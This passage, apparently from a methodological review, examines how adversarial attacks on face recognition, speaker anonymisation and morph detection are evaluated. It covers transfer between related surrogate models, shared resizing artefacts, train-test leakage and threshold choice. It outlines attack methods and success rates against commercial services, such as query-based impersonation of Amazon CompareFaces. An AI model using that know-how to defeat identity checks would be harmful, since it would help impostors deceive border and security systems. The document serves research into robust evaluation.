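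| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training protects a target against attacks from ordinary surrogates but not against attacks from adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained surrogates lower accuracy by 6.3 points more than ordinary surrogates do when the target is ordinary, and by 34.9 points more when the target is adversarially trained. They are therefore somewhat better at attacking models in general, but most of their advantage appears only when the target shares their training method.

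Awad and colleagues explain this with maps of the image regions that influence each network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the ordinary network relied on patches of feathers and background, while the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs. Networks that depend on such visible parts would have the same weaknesses. A few maps are weak evidence, but the idea fits Smith and colleagues' model inversion results, in which an adversarially trained evaluator gave its highest scores to reconstructions from targets with similar training.

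The finding may also help explain a puzzling result from Richards and colleagues. When they adversarially trained both the surrogate and the target, the target's accuracy under attack was up to 5.9 points lower than with an ordinary pair, and it fell most when the models shared few classes. They suggest that the target had learned to resist only attacks based on its own classes. A stronger surrogate could also have contributed, but they changed both models at once and so could not separate the two effects. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images too, so some of the fall may be unrelated to the attack.

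Awad and colleagues trained the networks to resist changes of up to 2 brightness levels but attacked them with changes of up to 16, so models trained against larger changes might hold up better. All the surrogates and targets were also trained on ImageNet. The experiment shows that a shared training method strengthens transfer when the training images are the same, but it does not show whether an attacker with different images would gain as much. Repeating it with the surrogates and targets trained on separate image collections would test this.

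## Why several face recognition models may count as one

Researchers who test adversarial faces often leave one model out to guard against a shared representation. They optimise the attack on three recognition models and test it on a fourth, usually drawing the four from IR152, IRSE50, MobileFace and FaceNet. They repeat this with each model as the target. Some also test the attack on a commercial service. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) follows this pattern, with Face++, Baidu and Aliyun as the services.

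Suppose an attacker wants an image $x'$ to pass for person $t$. If $f_i$ is the function that computes model $i$'s embedding and model $j$ is the one left out, the attacker reduces

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\lambda_i\big[1-\cos\big(f_i(x'),f_i(t)\big)\big],$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ set how much each surrogate counts. The attack succeeds if model $j$ accepts $x'$ as $t$. This is impersonation. In dodging, the aim is the reverse, to stop a model from matching a photograph to the person who is really in it. People who want to keep their holiday pictures out of face search engines would use dodging.

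Researchers usually average the four results and report the average as the attack's success rate against unknown systems. That is reasonable only if each left-out model differs from the surrogates about as much as an unknown system would.

### Where the four models come from

Many papers use the same copies of these models. The published code for *AMT-GAN* (CGCL-codes, 2022), a method that hides identity with digital makeup, credits its recognition models to an earlier attack, *Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021). *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) found that the code for a later method, GIFT, refers readers to AMT-GAN for the models. Ten of the 13 methods it surveyed also use the same four thresholds. Several papers that report high transfer may therefore have tested the same four files, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.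 Researchers who adjust a method until it does well on all four models have also used information from the left-out model, even if the attack never uses its gradients.

IR152 and IRSE50 are residual networks of the same type, with 152 and 50 layers, and IRSE50 has extra blocks that reweight its features. MobileFace is a compact network for phones. All three take images of 112 by 112 pixels, and Parlayıcı and colleagues call them InsightFace models, after a public software library. FaceNet, named after a method from 2015, takes images of 160 by 160 pixels.

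The training photographs and loss functions are harder to trace. AMT-GAN's instructions list neither, and a model's name does not identify them, because public libraries let users combine one network design with many losses and datasets. Zhao announced in *face.evoLVe* in 2019 that an IR-152 model was being trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs, with the faces aligned to 112 by 112 pixels. This could be the IR152 in the pool, but no document connects the two. It is therefore unclear whether the four models share training photographs or a loss function.

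Deployed systems normally align a face by finding five landmarks, rotating and scaling the face to fit a standard template, and cropping the picture. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the pool's inherited thresholds come close to their nominal FMR of 1% on such crops but are too lenient on whole photographs. This is indirect evidence that whoever set the thresholds used aligned faces. Most of the later methods in the survey were nevertheless tested on whole photographs or on a simple box around the face.

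### A shared grid of pixels

When tested on whole photographs, IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace also share a resizing step. It shrinks each photograph from 256 to 112 pixels across, computing the new pixels from a regular grid of positions in the original. An attacker who optimises through this step can fit changes to those positions. Because all three models use the same grid, a change fitted to one reaches the other two intact.

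Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this by shifting the grid half an output pixel, which makes almost no visible difference. They used MI-FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM, for a dodging attack.

| Left-out model | Success on the original grid | Success after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0% | 10.5% |
| IRSE50 | 47.5% | 3.0% |
| MobileFace | 57.5% | 5.5% |
| FaceNet | 47.5% | 36.5% |

Most of the apparent transfer among the three related models depended on their shared grid. FaceNet, which uses a different grid, lost only 11 points. When Parlayıcı and colleagues forced FaceNet onto the 112-pixel grid, the gap between its results on whole photographs and on aligned crops grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points, as expected if the shared grid had been helping the attack.

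This explanation does not apply to every attack. AMT-GAN lost only 2.0 points under the same shift, and DiffAM, a diffusion-based makeup method, lost 1.2, because their changes are smoother. Skipping alignment can also make an attack look weaker. TIP-IM, the only surveyed method that aligns faces in its own evaluation, succeeded 17.8% of the time on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned crops.

### DiffAttack

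Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *DiffAttack*, use the pool to test impersonation with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They add noise to a compressed version of the source photograph and have the generator restore it. Over 45 steps, they train a small add-on to the generator so that the three surrogates match the restored face to the target person. The loss rewards similarity to the target and movement towards the target, and penalises remaining similarity to the source.

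These are the success rates in per cent at a nominal FMR of 1%, averaged over FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, with two earlier diffusion methods from the same comparison:

| Method | IR152 | IRSE50 | MobileFace | FaceNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 88.6 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 62.6 | 84.9 |
| DiffAIM | 81.4 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 66.2 | 83.0 |
| DiffAM | 63.7 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 74.4 |

DiffAttack has the best average but not the best result on FaceNet. Its lead over DiffAIM comes entirely from the three models that share an input size. If those three counted as one model and FaceNet as another, the lead would shrink from 1.9 points to less than 0.1. FaceNet is also the only target whose input size differs from that of all its surrogates, so attacking it is arguably the closest of the four tests to attacking an unknown system.

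Attacks on FaceNet had the lowest success rate for 21 of the 22 combinations of method and dataset in the comparison. But the rates on the other three models were not always similar. DiffAM's rate on IR152 was almost as low as its rate on FaceNet, while its rates on the other two models were more than 20 points higher. As in the morphing tests, a low rate may just mean that the target model is hard to fool. DiffAttack's rate on FaceNet is listed as 62.63% for both datasets. An exact match between two separate sets of 1,000 images is unlikely, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

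### Attacking a system through related encoders

A study of de-identification shows more directly how much a related surrogate helps an attacker. De-identification software replaces a face in a picture with a synthetic one and keeps the pose and expression. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, attacked FIVA, which uses ArcFace to measure the original identity and then picks a different one. If an attacker alters the photograph so that ArcFace measures the identity incorrectly, the replacement may still resemble the original person.

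Rosberg and colleagues computed the alterations with seven surrogates and checked the altered faces with six recognition models. ArcFace, CosFace, AdaFace, MagFace and ElasticFace are related because all five learn to separate people by the angle between embeddings. FaceNet uses straight-line distance instead. The seventh surrogate, a ResNet, had been trained on ImageNet to classify everyday objects. The table gives the percentage of altered faces that an evaluator still matched to the original person, averaged over the attack types, at an FMR of 0.1%.

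| Surrogate | Evaluator is the surrogate itself | Average of the other evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (also used by FIVA) | 21.87 | 19.73 |
| ElasticFace | 10.62 | 8.58 |
| CosFace | 9.55 | 8.28 |
| AdaFace | 8.94 | 7.04 |
| MagFace | 5.41 | 4.01 |
| FaceNet | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| ImageNet ResNet | – | 1.83 |

Without an attack, the average was 0.17%. The four models related to ArcFace were less effective than ArcFace itself but clearly more effective than the two unrelated surrogates. FaceNet was no more useful than a network that had never learned to recognise faces. Replacing angles with straight-line distances in the attack's objective made almost no difference, so the advantage comes from what the networks learned rather than from the choice of objective.

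The similarity between the models could come from shared training photographs as well as from the loss function. OpenVINO's *face recognition resnet50 arcface* describes a public ArcFace model trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and the public ElasticFace model was trained on a different cleaned version of the same collection. If Rosberg and colleagues used these or similar models, ArcFace and ElasticFace shared both a type of loss and many training photographs, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

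Using the same model as surrogate and evaluator mattered much less. Some evaluators are stricter than others, which is why the first column of results is mostly higher than the second. CosFace matched 9.55% of the faces from CosFace attacks and 11.37% of those from ElasticFace attacks. For every pair among AdaFace, CosFace and ElasticFace, the average match rate was slightly lower when the models scored their own attacks than when they scored each other's. One likely reason is that FIVA generates a new face, which removes most of the noise that could have fooled the evaluator directly.

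These three evaluators also gave results within 1.4 points of each other for each surrogate, so the second and third added little to the first. MagFace, by contrast, matched between 5.4% and 8.0% of the faces whatever the surrogate, including the ImageNet network. Rosberg and colleagues cite a match rate with MagFace as evidence that even an unrelated surrogate can cause leakage. But after they retrained FIVA's encoder to resist attacks, MagFace matched 5.87% of the faces with no attack, so its matches are weak evidence of transfer.

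### How to measure dependence

Similar names and similar average rates are only hints that two models depend on each other. One direct test is to give both models the same photographs and compare their embeddings. The individual numbers can't be compared, because each network has its own coordinates, but the pattern of similarities between faces can. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ hold the two models' embeddings of the same $n$ photographs, one per row, with the average of each column subtracted. A standard measure, linear centred kernel alignment, is

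$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|Z_1^{\top}Z_2\|_F^2}{\|Z_1^{\top}Z_1\|_F\,\|Z_2^{\top}Z_2\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two sets of embeddings differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and close to 0 if their patterns have little in common.

Another test is to look for a matrix $W$ that maps one model's embeddings to the other's, fitting it on images of some people and testing it on images of others. If $W$ is a pure rotation, it leaves all cosine similarities unchanged. An image that reaches a goal in one space then reaches it in the other too, provided that $W$ also maps the embeddings of manipulated images correctly. It may not, because an attack can push an image into a region where the two networks' embeddings no longer match under $W$.

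Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, use such a map in an attack, although they do not present it as a test of dependence. They choose 100 reference faces and ask the target model how similar each one is to the person they want to impersonate. Let the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the embeddings of the reference faces in the target model and in the attacker's own model. If $x$ is the person's embedding in the target model, the attacker computes

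$$Wx=A_2^{\top}(A_1A_1^{\top})^{-1}A_1x$$

and turns the rescaled result into a picture. The attacker never sees $A_1$ or $x$, because the similarity scores supply $A_1x$ and $A_1A_1^{\top}$. Since $WA_1^{\top}=A_2^{\top}$, the map sends every reference face to its correct place in the attacker's model. The attack can work on other people only if the two spaces are related in a roughly linear way.

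The most relevant measure for an evaluation is whether attacks succeed on the same samples. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the images and both accept a share $p_{12}$, the correlation of their results is

$$r=\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

This requires the result for each image, but DiffAttack reports only overall rates. Leave-one-out testing also changes the surrogates used to make the images for each target. A better test would fix the surrogates and try the same images on several models that played no part in making them. It would compare similarity scores as well as passes and failures. If one model accepts 93% of the images and another 63%, the $r$ computed from passes and failures cannot rise above about 0.35, even if every image that fools the stricter model also fools the other.

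The models' results are correlated partly because two people who look alike are easier for any recogniser to confuse, whether or not the models share an origin. Researchers should therefore compare pairs of people who were about equally similar before the attack.

### Four models with the information of about 1.2

Suppose $m$ models give results with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of models has correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

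$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)r\big].$$

With independent models, it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of models. The effective number of independent models is therefore

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

For four models with an average correlation of 0.8, $m_{\text{eff}}$ is $4/3.4\approx1.18$, so the four results reduce uncertainty roughly as much as 1.2 independent results would. More models of the same kind would hardly help, because $m_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 here. The 0.8 is an illustration, not an estimate for the usual pool.

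The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. If the variances are equal, the average correlation still gives the right effective number for a simple average of the models, but it hides any groups of closely correlated models. If three models have correlations of 0.9 with one another and 0.2 with FaceNet, the average correlation is 0.55 and the effective number is about 1.5. Giving FaceNet nearly half the weight, instead of a quarter, would raise the effective number to 1.7.

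A high effective number would still not make the pool representative, because the formula describes only random variation. If four models shared a weakness that deployed systems lack, their results would all be wrong in the same direction.

### A real weakness or an artefact of the pool?

A good reply to this criticism is that companies that sell face recognition may also use margin losses, public photographs of celebrities and the standard five-point alignment. An attack that transfers among related research models would then transfer to commercial products for the same reason. As with the non-robust features discussed earlier, the shared weakness would be a real danger even though common origins explain the transfer.

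Tests on commercial services could settle how far this is true. Researchers would need to send the same images to the left-out model and to services from several companies. They would also need to check the thresholds on unaltered photographs of different people, and to measure a baseline success rate using equally visible changes made without a recogniser. If the weakness is shared, attacks should succeed on the services well above the baseline rate, and the images that fool the left-out model should fool the services more often than other images of similar people do. If the result is an artefact of the pool, success on the services should fall towards the baseline while success on the left-out model stays high. Comparing surrogates from the pool with equally accurate but unrelated ones would then show whether the services share the pool's particular weaknesses.

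Few published tests come close to this. For Face++, DiffAttack gives only confidence scores on example images, and the 2023 makeup study reports average confidence for its three services, but a higher score does not necessarily turn a rejection into a match. *ReFace* (2022) reports accuracy. Its attack, which uses no feedback from the services, lowered identification accuracy on Amazon's service from 82% to 16.4% and verification accuracy on Microsoft's from 91% to 50.1%. These are large effects on products outside any research pool, though both companies may have changed their models since.

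Parlayıcı and colleagues found much less transfer. In their test on whole photographs, MI-FGSM had a dodging rate of 72.0%, but only 13.1% on Face++. Their laboratory test with aligned crops gave 13.0%, which suggests that most of the gap came from how the pool's models received the photographs. Two attacks with laboratory rates of 100% and 72% reached only 18% and 8% on Amazon's service. Tests on aligned crops predicted Amazon's results better than tests on whole photographs did, but were still off by 23.8 points on average, so alignment alone does not explain the difference.

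Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested three newer public recognisers that had never been used as surrogates. One of their attacks, which concentrates its changes on the face, had a dodging rate of 86.0% on the usual pool with aligned crops. On the newer models, the rates were 25.8% for a ResNet-50, 20.5% for a ResNet-100 and 73.1% for a MobileFaceNet, which has the same type of design as MobileFace. The ResNet-50 and the MobileFaceNet were trained on the same photographs, so training data cannot explain the difference between them. The MobileFaceNet could be more vulnerable because it resembles MobileFace, or because small networks are easier to fool. When alignment was included in the optimisation, the rates rose to between 78.4% and 97.5%. A well-prepared attacker with only the old pool can therefore often evade newer models.

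Kim and colleagues provide the clearest comparison on a single commercial service, Amazon's CompareFaces. At its default threshold, their impersonation attack without queries succeeded in 47.96% of cases for male faces made to match people in LFW, but in only 0.01% for people in FairFace, a demographically balanced collection. When the attack used similarity scores for the 100 reference faces, it succeeded in 91.45% of cases for LFW and 93.87% for FairFace. The service's embeddings must therefore have enough in common with those of a public model for a linear map between them to preserve identity, even for people on whom the attack without queries almost always failed. At the much stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the attack with scores succeeded in 5.95% of cases for LFW and 13.70% for FairFace.

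## Leakage through test subjects, recordings, image pairs and thresholds

An evaluation can be misleading even when the attacker, the target and the evaluator use unrelated models. The test recordings or photographs may contain clues that would be missing in practice, and the threshold for success may be loose enough to include attempts that a working system would reject.

### Recognising speakers by their books

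Speaker anonymisation software alters a recording so that listeners can still follow the words but cannot tell who is speaking. Researchers test it by playing the attacker: they train a speaker recognition network on anonymised speech, then use it to compare anonymised test recordings with other anonymised recordings of known speakers. They usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the network's error rate at the threshold where its false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. A good anonymiser has a high EER, since 0% means that the attacker identifies everyone and 50% means that the attacker is guessing.

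Most of these tests use LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings in which different speakers usually read different books. In *Content Leakage in Librispeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) asked whether the network could be recognising the book instead of the voice. They used an anonymiser that transcribes each recording and then synthesises new speech from the transcript. The transcript doesn't record the speaker's pitch, timbre or timing, so if the network still identifies people, it must be using their words.

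It identified some of them, with an EER of 34.8%. Franzreb and colleagues then trained the network on less information, first on the sequence of speech sounds with the duration of each, then on the sounds alone. They repeated the tests on EdAcc, a collection of conversations between people with many accents. The table gives the EERs in per cent for networks trained on LibriSpeech.

| Test recordings | What the network receives | Original speech | Speech synthesised from the transcript |
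|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | full audio | 0.4 | 34.8 |
| LibriSpeech | speech sounds and durations | 23.7 | 34.5 |
| LibriSpeech | speech sounds only | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| EdAcc | full audio | 6.5 | 45.9 |
| EdAcc | speech sounds and durations | 39.0 | 45.0 |
| EdAcc | speech sounds only | 42.1 | 48.5 |

An attacker who uses only the sounds does nearly as well on synthetic LibriSpeech recordings as on the originals, because both contain the same words apart from transcription errors. Durations help the attacker only with original speech, which keeps the speaker's own rhythm.

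Part of the effect is visible even in a count of speech sounds. The speaker who was easiest to identify, with an individual EER of 7.9%, had the most unusual mix of sounds. That speaker was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, an 1899 book. Across all speakers, unusualness of the mix and ease of identification had a correlation of 0.59.

The test is supposed to measure how well the software hides a voice. On LibriSpeech, software that hides the voice perfectly but leaves the words unchanged scores about 35% against this attacker, so a reader who expects 50% would mistake a perfect result for a partial failure. Comparisons between anonymisers can also mislead, because software that garbles the words removes some of the attacker's clues and could score higher without hiding the voice any better.

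Franzreb and colleagues treat the result for synthesised speech as the upper limit of achievable privacy, but that limit depends on the attacker. An earlier test of the same kind of anonymiser, in which the attacker used a smaller network, gave an EER of 48.2%. Presumably the same clues were present, but the smaller network was too weak to use them.

An attacker who has two recordings of someone reading the same book could link them by their content. But an attacker trying to match an anonymous witness to a podcast would rarely find the same text in both. The LibriSpeech score is valid for the first attacker but overstates how well the second would do.

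EdAcc leaks less, although the table exaggerates the difference. A network trained only on audiobooks is worse at attacking conversations, as its EER of 6.5% on the original speech shows. When Franzreb and colleagues added EdAcc recordings to the training data, the EER for synthesised speech fell to 43.3% on EdAcc, compared with 35.6% on LibriSpeech. Their conclusion that nobody can use EdAcc's content to identify speakers is therefore slightly too strong. For example, the EER for Irish, American and Jamaican speakers was about 42% when the network compared them with everyone, but above 47% within each accent group. They attribute this to vocabulary that members of each group share.

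### Choosing pairs of people who look alike

A morph is more likely to match both contributors if they already look alike. For example, if the cosine similarity between the two people rises from 0 to 0.3, the ideal morph's similarity to each of them rises from 0.71 to 0.81. Researchers therefore look for similar pairs, as a criminal looking for an accomplice might. They often measure resemblance by the distance between embeddings, so they must choose a network to compute them.

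When pairs of faces are chosen for morphing because one network gives them the highest similarity scores, the morphs tend to do better on that network than on others. The scores reflect both real resemblance and the network's own errors, so picking the highest selects for both. The resemblance carries over to another network, but the errors carry over only if both networks make them. Suppose two networks' scores for pairs of strangers are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Pairs that score $z$ standard deviations above the mean on the first network will average $\rho z$ standard deviations above the mean on the second. With a correlation of 0.5, pairs chosen at four standard deviations above the mean on one network average only two on the other.

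Kessler, Raja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*, compared four networks for choosing which people to morph together: ArcFace, MagFace, VGG-Face and DeepFace. They started with 3,337 people who had at least five photographs each. For each network, they repeatedly took the closest remaining pair of the same gender and ethnicity who were no more than five years apart in age. As a control, they paired people at random within the same demographic limits. They made morphs with three landmark tools and MIPGAN, and tested them on the same four networks and two commercial systems.

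The morphs were more successful when the same network was used to select the image pairs and to test the morphs. Selecting similar pairs also had a real effect, since it helped against the commercial systems, which were not used for the selection. With one of the landmark tools, 70% to 90% of the morphs from selected pairs fooled at least four of the six systems in at least one attempt, compared with 47% from random pairs.

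The choice of judges also affected which network appeared to select the best pairs. On an average form of morphing attack potential, the pairs from VGG-Face scored 0.322 with all six judges and those from MagFace scored 0.317. Kessler and colleagues then removed VGG-Face and DeepFace as judges because they rejected too many genuine photographs. The order reversed, with 0.580 for VGG-Face's pairs and 0.614 for MagFace's. One would expect this if VGG-Face had been biased towards its own pairs, although removing two weak judges could have changed the order for other reasons. ArcFace and MagFace still judged their own pairs on the smaller panel. The commercial systems are the only neutral judges, but they accepted most morphs even from random pairs, so their results are of little use for ranking the methods.

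Whether it is a flaw to choose pairs with the same network that scores them depends on the attacker. An attacker with a database of possible accomplices could search it with a public network, and if the border gate uses that network too, the high score is correct. For claims about an unknown gate, researchers should choose pairs with a network they don't use for scoring. They should also consider how many candidates an attacker would have, since few criminals can choose from thousands of people.

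The selection can also be much less strict. Damer and colleagues started with only 102 people and used ElasticFace to pick the 250 most similar pairs in each of four groups. If half the people were women, each group had about 1,275 possible pairs, and the selection kept about a fifth.

### A generator adapted to the test photographs

Test information can enter a MIPGAN morph through the image generator as well as the identity loss. MIPGAN fine-tuned its generator on photographs from FRGC, and later studies often take their test pairs from the same collection. The generator has therefore learned the collection's typical lighting, backgrounds and image quality. If the fine-tuning photographs included the people in the test pairs, it may also have learned something about their faces. It can then reproduce each source photograph more accurately, so the morph keeps more of both identities.

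A real attacker would have some of this, since they have their own photographs and an accomplice's and could fine-tune a generator on them. But they would rarely have hundreds of other photographs taken under the same conditions, and they would not have the pictures that the gate's camera will take later. In these tests, the substitutes for those later pictures come from the same collection. Comparing MIPGAN with a method whose generator was trained only on FFHQ therefore mixes the quality of the morphing method with MIPGAN's advantage from familiar photographs.

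To measure this advantage, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the generator on FRGC photographs of people who appear in no morph, and another on the same number of photographs of the contributors. Comparing the first copy with an unadapted generator would show how much the generator gains from training on the collection, and comparing the two copies would show how much more it gains from training on the contributors themselves.

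### Morph detectors that have seen the test before

Overlap between training and test data can make a defence look strong in the same way. A morph detector is a classifier that decides whether a photograph is genuine or a morph. Its equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of morphs it misses equals the share of genuine photographs it rejects. With such overlap, a detector can get a low EER by recognising people, a photographic style or the traces of a particular morphing tool.

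Keeping the people in the training and test sets separate means discarding many morphs, because each morph combines two people. If researchers assign 80% of people to training and 20% to testing, 64% of random pairs fall entirely within the training group and 4% entirely within the test group. The other 32% contain one person from each group, so the researchers have to discard them. Splitting the pairs at random keeps every morph but puts many of the same people in both sets. If each person is in ten pairs and a fifth of the pairs go into the test set, the chance that a given contributor to a test morph appears in no training morph is about $0.2^9$, or one in two million.

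*Towards Robust Evaluation of Face Morphing Detection* (Spreeuwers, Schils and Veldhuis, 2018) criticised an earlier study for letting people overlap in this way. That study had reported missing only 1.73% of morphs. The detector in a later study without this overlap did far worse, rejecting about 40% of genuine photographs at a setting that missed 10% of morphs. However, the pictures in the later study had also been printed and scanned, so the overlap cannot explain the whole difference.

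In their own experiment, Spreeuwers and colleagues kept the people in the training and test sets separate and varied the collection. Their detector counts small patterns of light and dark in a face. When they trained and tested it on the same collection, its EER was between 2.5% and 5% for three collections and 17% for a fourth, which had low resolution. When they trained it on the FRGC collection and tested it on ARF, the EER was 80%, and in the other direction it was 79%. Training on half of each of these two collections and testing on both gave an EER of 35%.

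An EER of 80% is much worse than guessing, and reversing every answer would reduce it to 20%. The patterns that indicated a morph in one collection must therefore have indicated a genuine photograph in the other. Even within a single collection, noise that people would hardly notice raised the detector's EER from about 5% to more than 20%.

Damer and colleagues used different people and different source photographs for training and testing. One of their detectors, based on MixFaceNet, was trained on synthetic faces and on morphs the researchers made from those faces with OpenCV, a public software library. On morphs made from FRLL photographs, its EER was 4.60% for FaceMorpher, a commercial tool, and 20.62% for the second variant of MIPGAN. When set to reject only 1% of genuine photographs, it missed 5.5% of the FaceMorpher morphs and 81.6% of the MIPGAN morphs.

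The six detectors combined two architectures with three training sets. All the training morphs were made with OpenCV, and EERs on OpenCV test morphs were fairly stable, between 7.5% and 16.4%. EERs ranged from 5.3% to 95.4% on MorDIFF morphs and from 0% to 61% on FaceMorpher morphs. Testing on morphs from the same tool used in training did not always give the lowest error, but it avoided the worst failures. A test limited to OpenCV morphs would therefore have missed those failures.

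Colbois and Marcel, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Attack-Agnostic Features for Morphing Attack Detection* (2024), varied the photographs and the morphing tools separately. They grouped the tools into landmark, GAN and diffusion families. The table gives the range of EERs, in per cent, for their MixFaceNet detector across the families in the test.

| Training photographs | Test photographs | Training morphs | EER |
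|---|---|---|---|
| FRGC | FRGC | all three families | 0.00 |
| FRGC | FRGC | one family, different from the test | 0.13–2.73 |
| FFHQ | FFHQ | all three families | 5.30–7.05 |
| FFHQ | FFHQ | one family, different from the test | 18.10–34.55 |
| FRGC | FRLL | all three families | 12.75–28.92 |
| FFHQ | FRLL | all three families | 1.47–11.76 |

On FRGC, the detector seems to handle unknown tools, with an EER below 3%. The same experiment on FFHQ gives EERs of up to 35%, so the good FRGC results must depend on something specific to that collection, perhaps its uniform lighting and backgrounds. Varied training photographs seem to help, since training on FFHQ worked much better on FRLL than training on FRGC did (last two rows).

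On FRGC, detectors may also have benefited from learning which people appear in morphs. Colbois and Marcel used different pairs for the training and test morphs, but the same person may have appeared in both. The genuine FRGC photographs came from people who appeared in no morph. Learning the people would help little on FFHQ, because each photograph went into only one pair.

Another experiment by Colbois and Marcel suggests that this shortcut was not essential. They modelled only genuine FRGC photographs and flagged anything unusual as a morph. The best version had an EER below 1% for every family, although it had no training morphs whose contributors it could learn. They did use morphs to choose some of the model's settings, but a few settings contain far less information about the attacks than thousands of labelled training images.

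By 2026, researchers were separating the photographs more strictly but often still used the same tools. Ramachandra (2026), in *R-FLoRA*, trained a detector on one collection, chose its settings on a second and tested it on two others. When he trained it on FERET, its EER was 7.14% on FRLL and 15.31% on MS40. When he trained it on FRGC, the EERs were 4.00% and 20.23%. Changing the test photographs therefore made the EER about two to five times as high. He used the same seven tools to make the morphs in all four collections, so these results do not support his claim that the detector works better on unseen morphing techniques.

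Ramachandra and Li (2026), in *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to detect morphs by comparing each passport photograph with a live picture. They tried 50 versions of the instructions on images of ten people, chose the best and tested it on images of 40 others. With the chosen instructions, GPT-4o missed 19.17% of the morphs, compared with 70.00% for instructions they wrote by hand, and rejected none of the 40 genuine photographs.

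The test used different people, but its morphs came from the same three tools as the morphs used to choose the instructions. The chosen instructions caught all 80 morphs from MIPGAN and Morph-PIPE and missed 23 of the 40 landmark morphs. Using the same tools in both steps therefore did not guarantee success, but it may have contributed to the perfect results on MIPGAN and Morph-PIPE. Leaving one tool out when choosing the instructions would show how much it contributed. Ramachandra and Li had a good reason for using only one collection, since the people in it had consented to having an outside service process their faces.

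### How the threshold changes the success rate

The choice of threshold can change an attack's success rate even when the attack stays the same. Suppose a network's embeddings have 512 dimensions and those of different people point in unrelated directions. Their cosine similarities then have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.044$, and are close to normally distributed. The threshold for an FMR of 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, or about 0.103. The threshold is about 0.137 for an FMR of 0.1% and about 0.164 for 0.01%.

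Now suppose an attack produces similarities with an average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share above a threshold $\tau$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.12-\tau}{0.05}\right).$$

The attack succeeds about 63% of the time at an FMR of 1%, 37% at 0.1% and 19% at 0.01%. The success rate falls proportionally more for a morph, which has to match two people. If the morph's similarities to the two people varied independently, its success rates at the same FMRs would be about 40%, 14% and 3.5%.

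Real networks have higher thresholds because strangers' embeddings are somewhat related. At an FMR of 0.1%, Kessler and colleagues' thresholds correspond to cosine similarities of 0.334 for MagFace and 0.502 for ArcFace. The example shows how sensitive a success rate can be when the attack's scores are close to the threshold, but it does not predict the result for any particular network.

A lenient threshold can also change which attack looks stronger. Damer and colleagues found that on ElasticFace, the first variant of MIPGAN scored higher than FaceMorpher at an FMR of 1% (98.0% to 96.2%) but lower at 0.1% (84.5% to 91.3%). The same reversal occurred on two of the other three networks. Nearly every morph passes at the lenient threshold, so the test barely separates good attacks from mediocre ones.

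Recent studies have used a wide range of thresholds. The last column applies each rule to the idealised attack above.

| Study | Type of attack | Threshold | Success of the idealised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadieh and Karimian | impersonation | nominal FMR of 1% | 63% |
| George and colleagues | template inversion | lowest EER (0.105 for ArcFace, 0.111 for AdaFace) | 62% and 57% |
| Damer and colleagues | morphing | FMR of 1% and of 0.1% | 63% and 37% |
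| Kessler and colleagues | morphing | FMR of 0.1% | 37% |
| Shen and colleagues | template inversion | FMR of 0.1% | 37% |
| Ngan and colleagues | morphing | FMR of 0.01% | 19% |

The second row comes from George, Yeh and colleagues' *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), which studied how much identity information remains in the embeddings of general-purpose image models such as CLIP. They reconstructed faces from those embeddings and used ArcFace and AdaFace to decide whether each reconstruction matched the original. A threshold at the lowest EER balances false matches against false rejections, while an operator would normally care much more about avoiding false matches. George and colleagues themselves cite deployed systems with FMRs between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

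George and colleagues use a lenient threshold of 0.105, which makes it easier for a reconstruction to count as a success. This is the cautious choice for their conclusion that the image models resist inversion, because attacks that fail at 0.105 would also fail at a higher threshold. It would be a poor basis for claiming that an attack is dangerous.

Fitting the threshold to the test photographs causes a different problem, because the FMR then holds for strangers in that collection, who may be more or less alike than those an operator has to tell apart. In the idealised example, suppose strangers' similarities have a standard deviation of 0.040 in the test collection but 0.050 at the gate. The threshold for an FMR of 0.1% is then 0.124 in the test and 0.155 at the gate, and the attack's success rate is 47% in the test but only 25% at the gate. If the strangers in the test were more alike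 than those at the gate, the test would understate the attack's success rate.

Setting a threshold on a small sample adds random error. Kessler and colleagues set their thresholds on 500 people from the collection that also supplied their morphs, with equal numbers of same-person and different-person comparisons. If those people had about seven photographs each, as in the cleaned collection, there were roughly 10,000 comparisons of each kind. The threshold for an FMR of 0.1% then depends on about ten different-person comparisons, and chance could easily make the true rate a third higher or lower.

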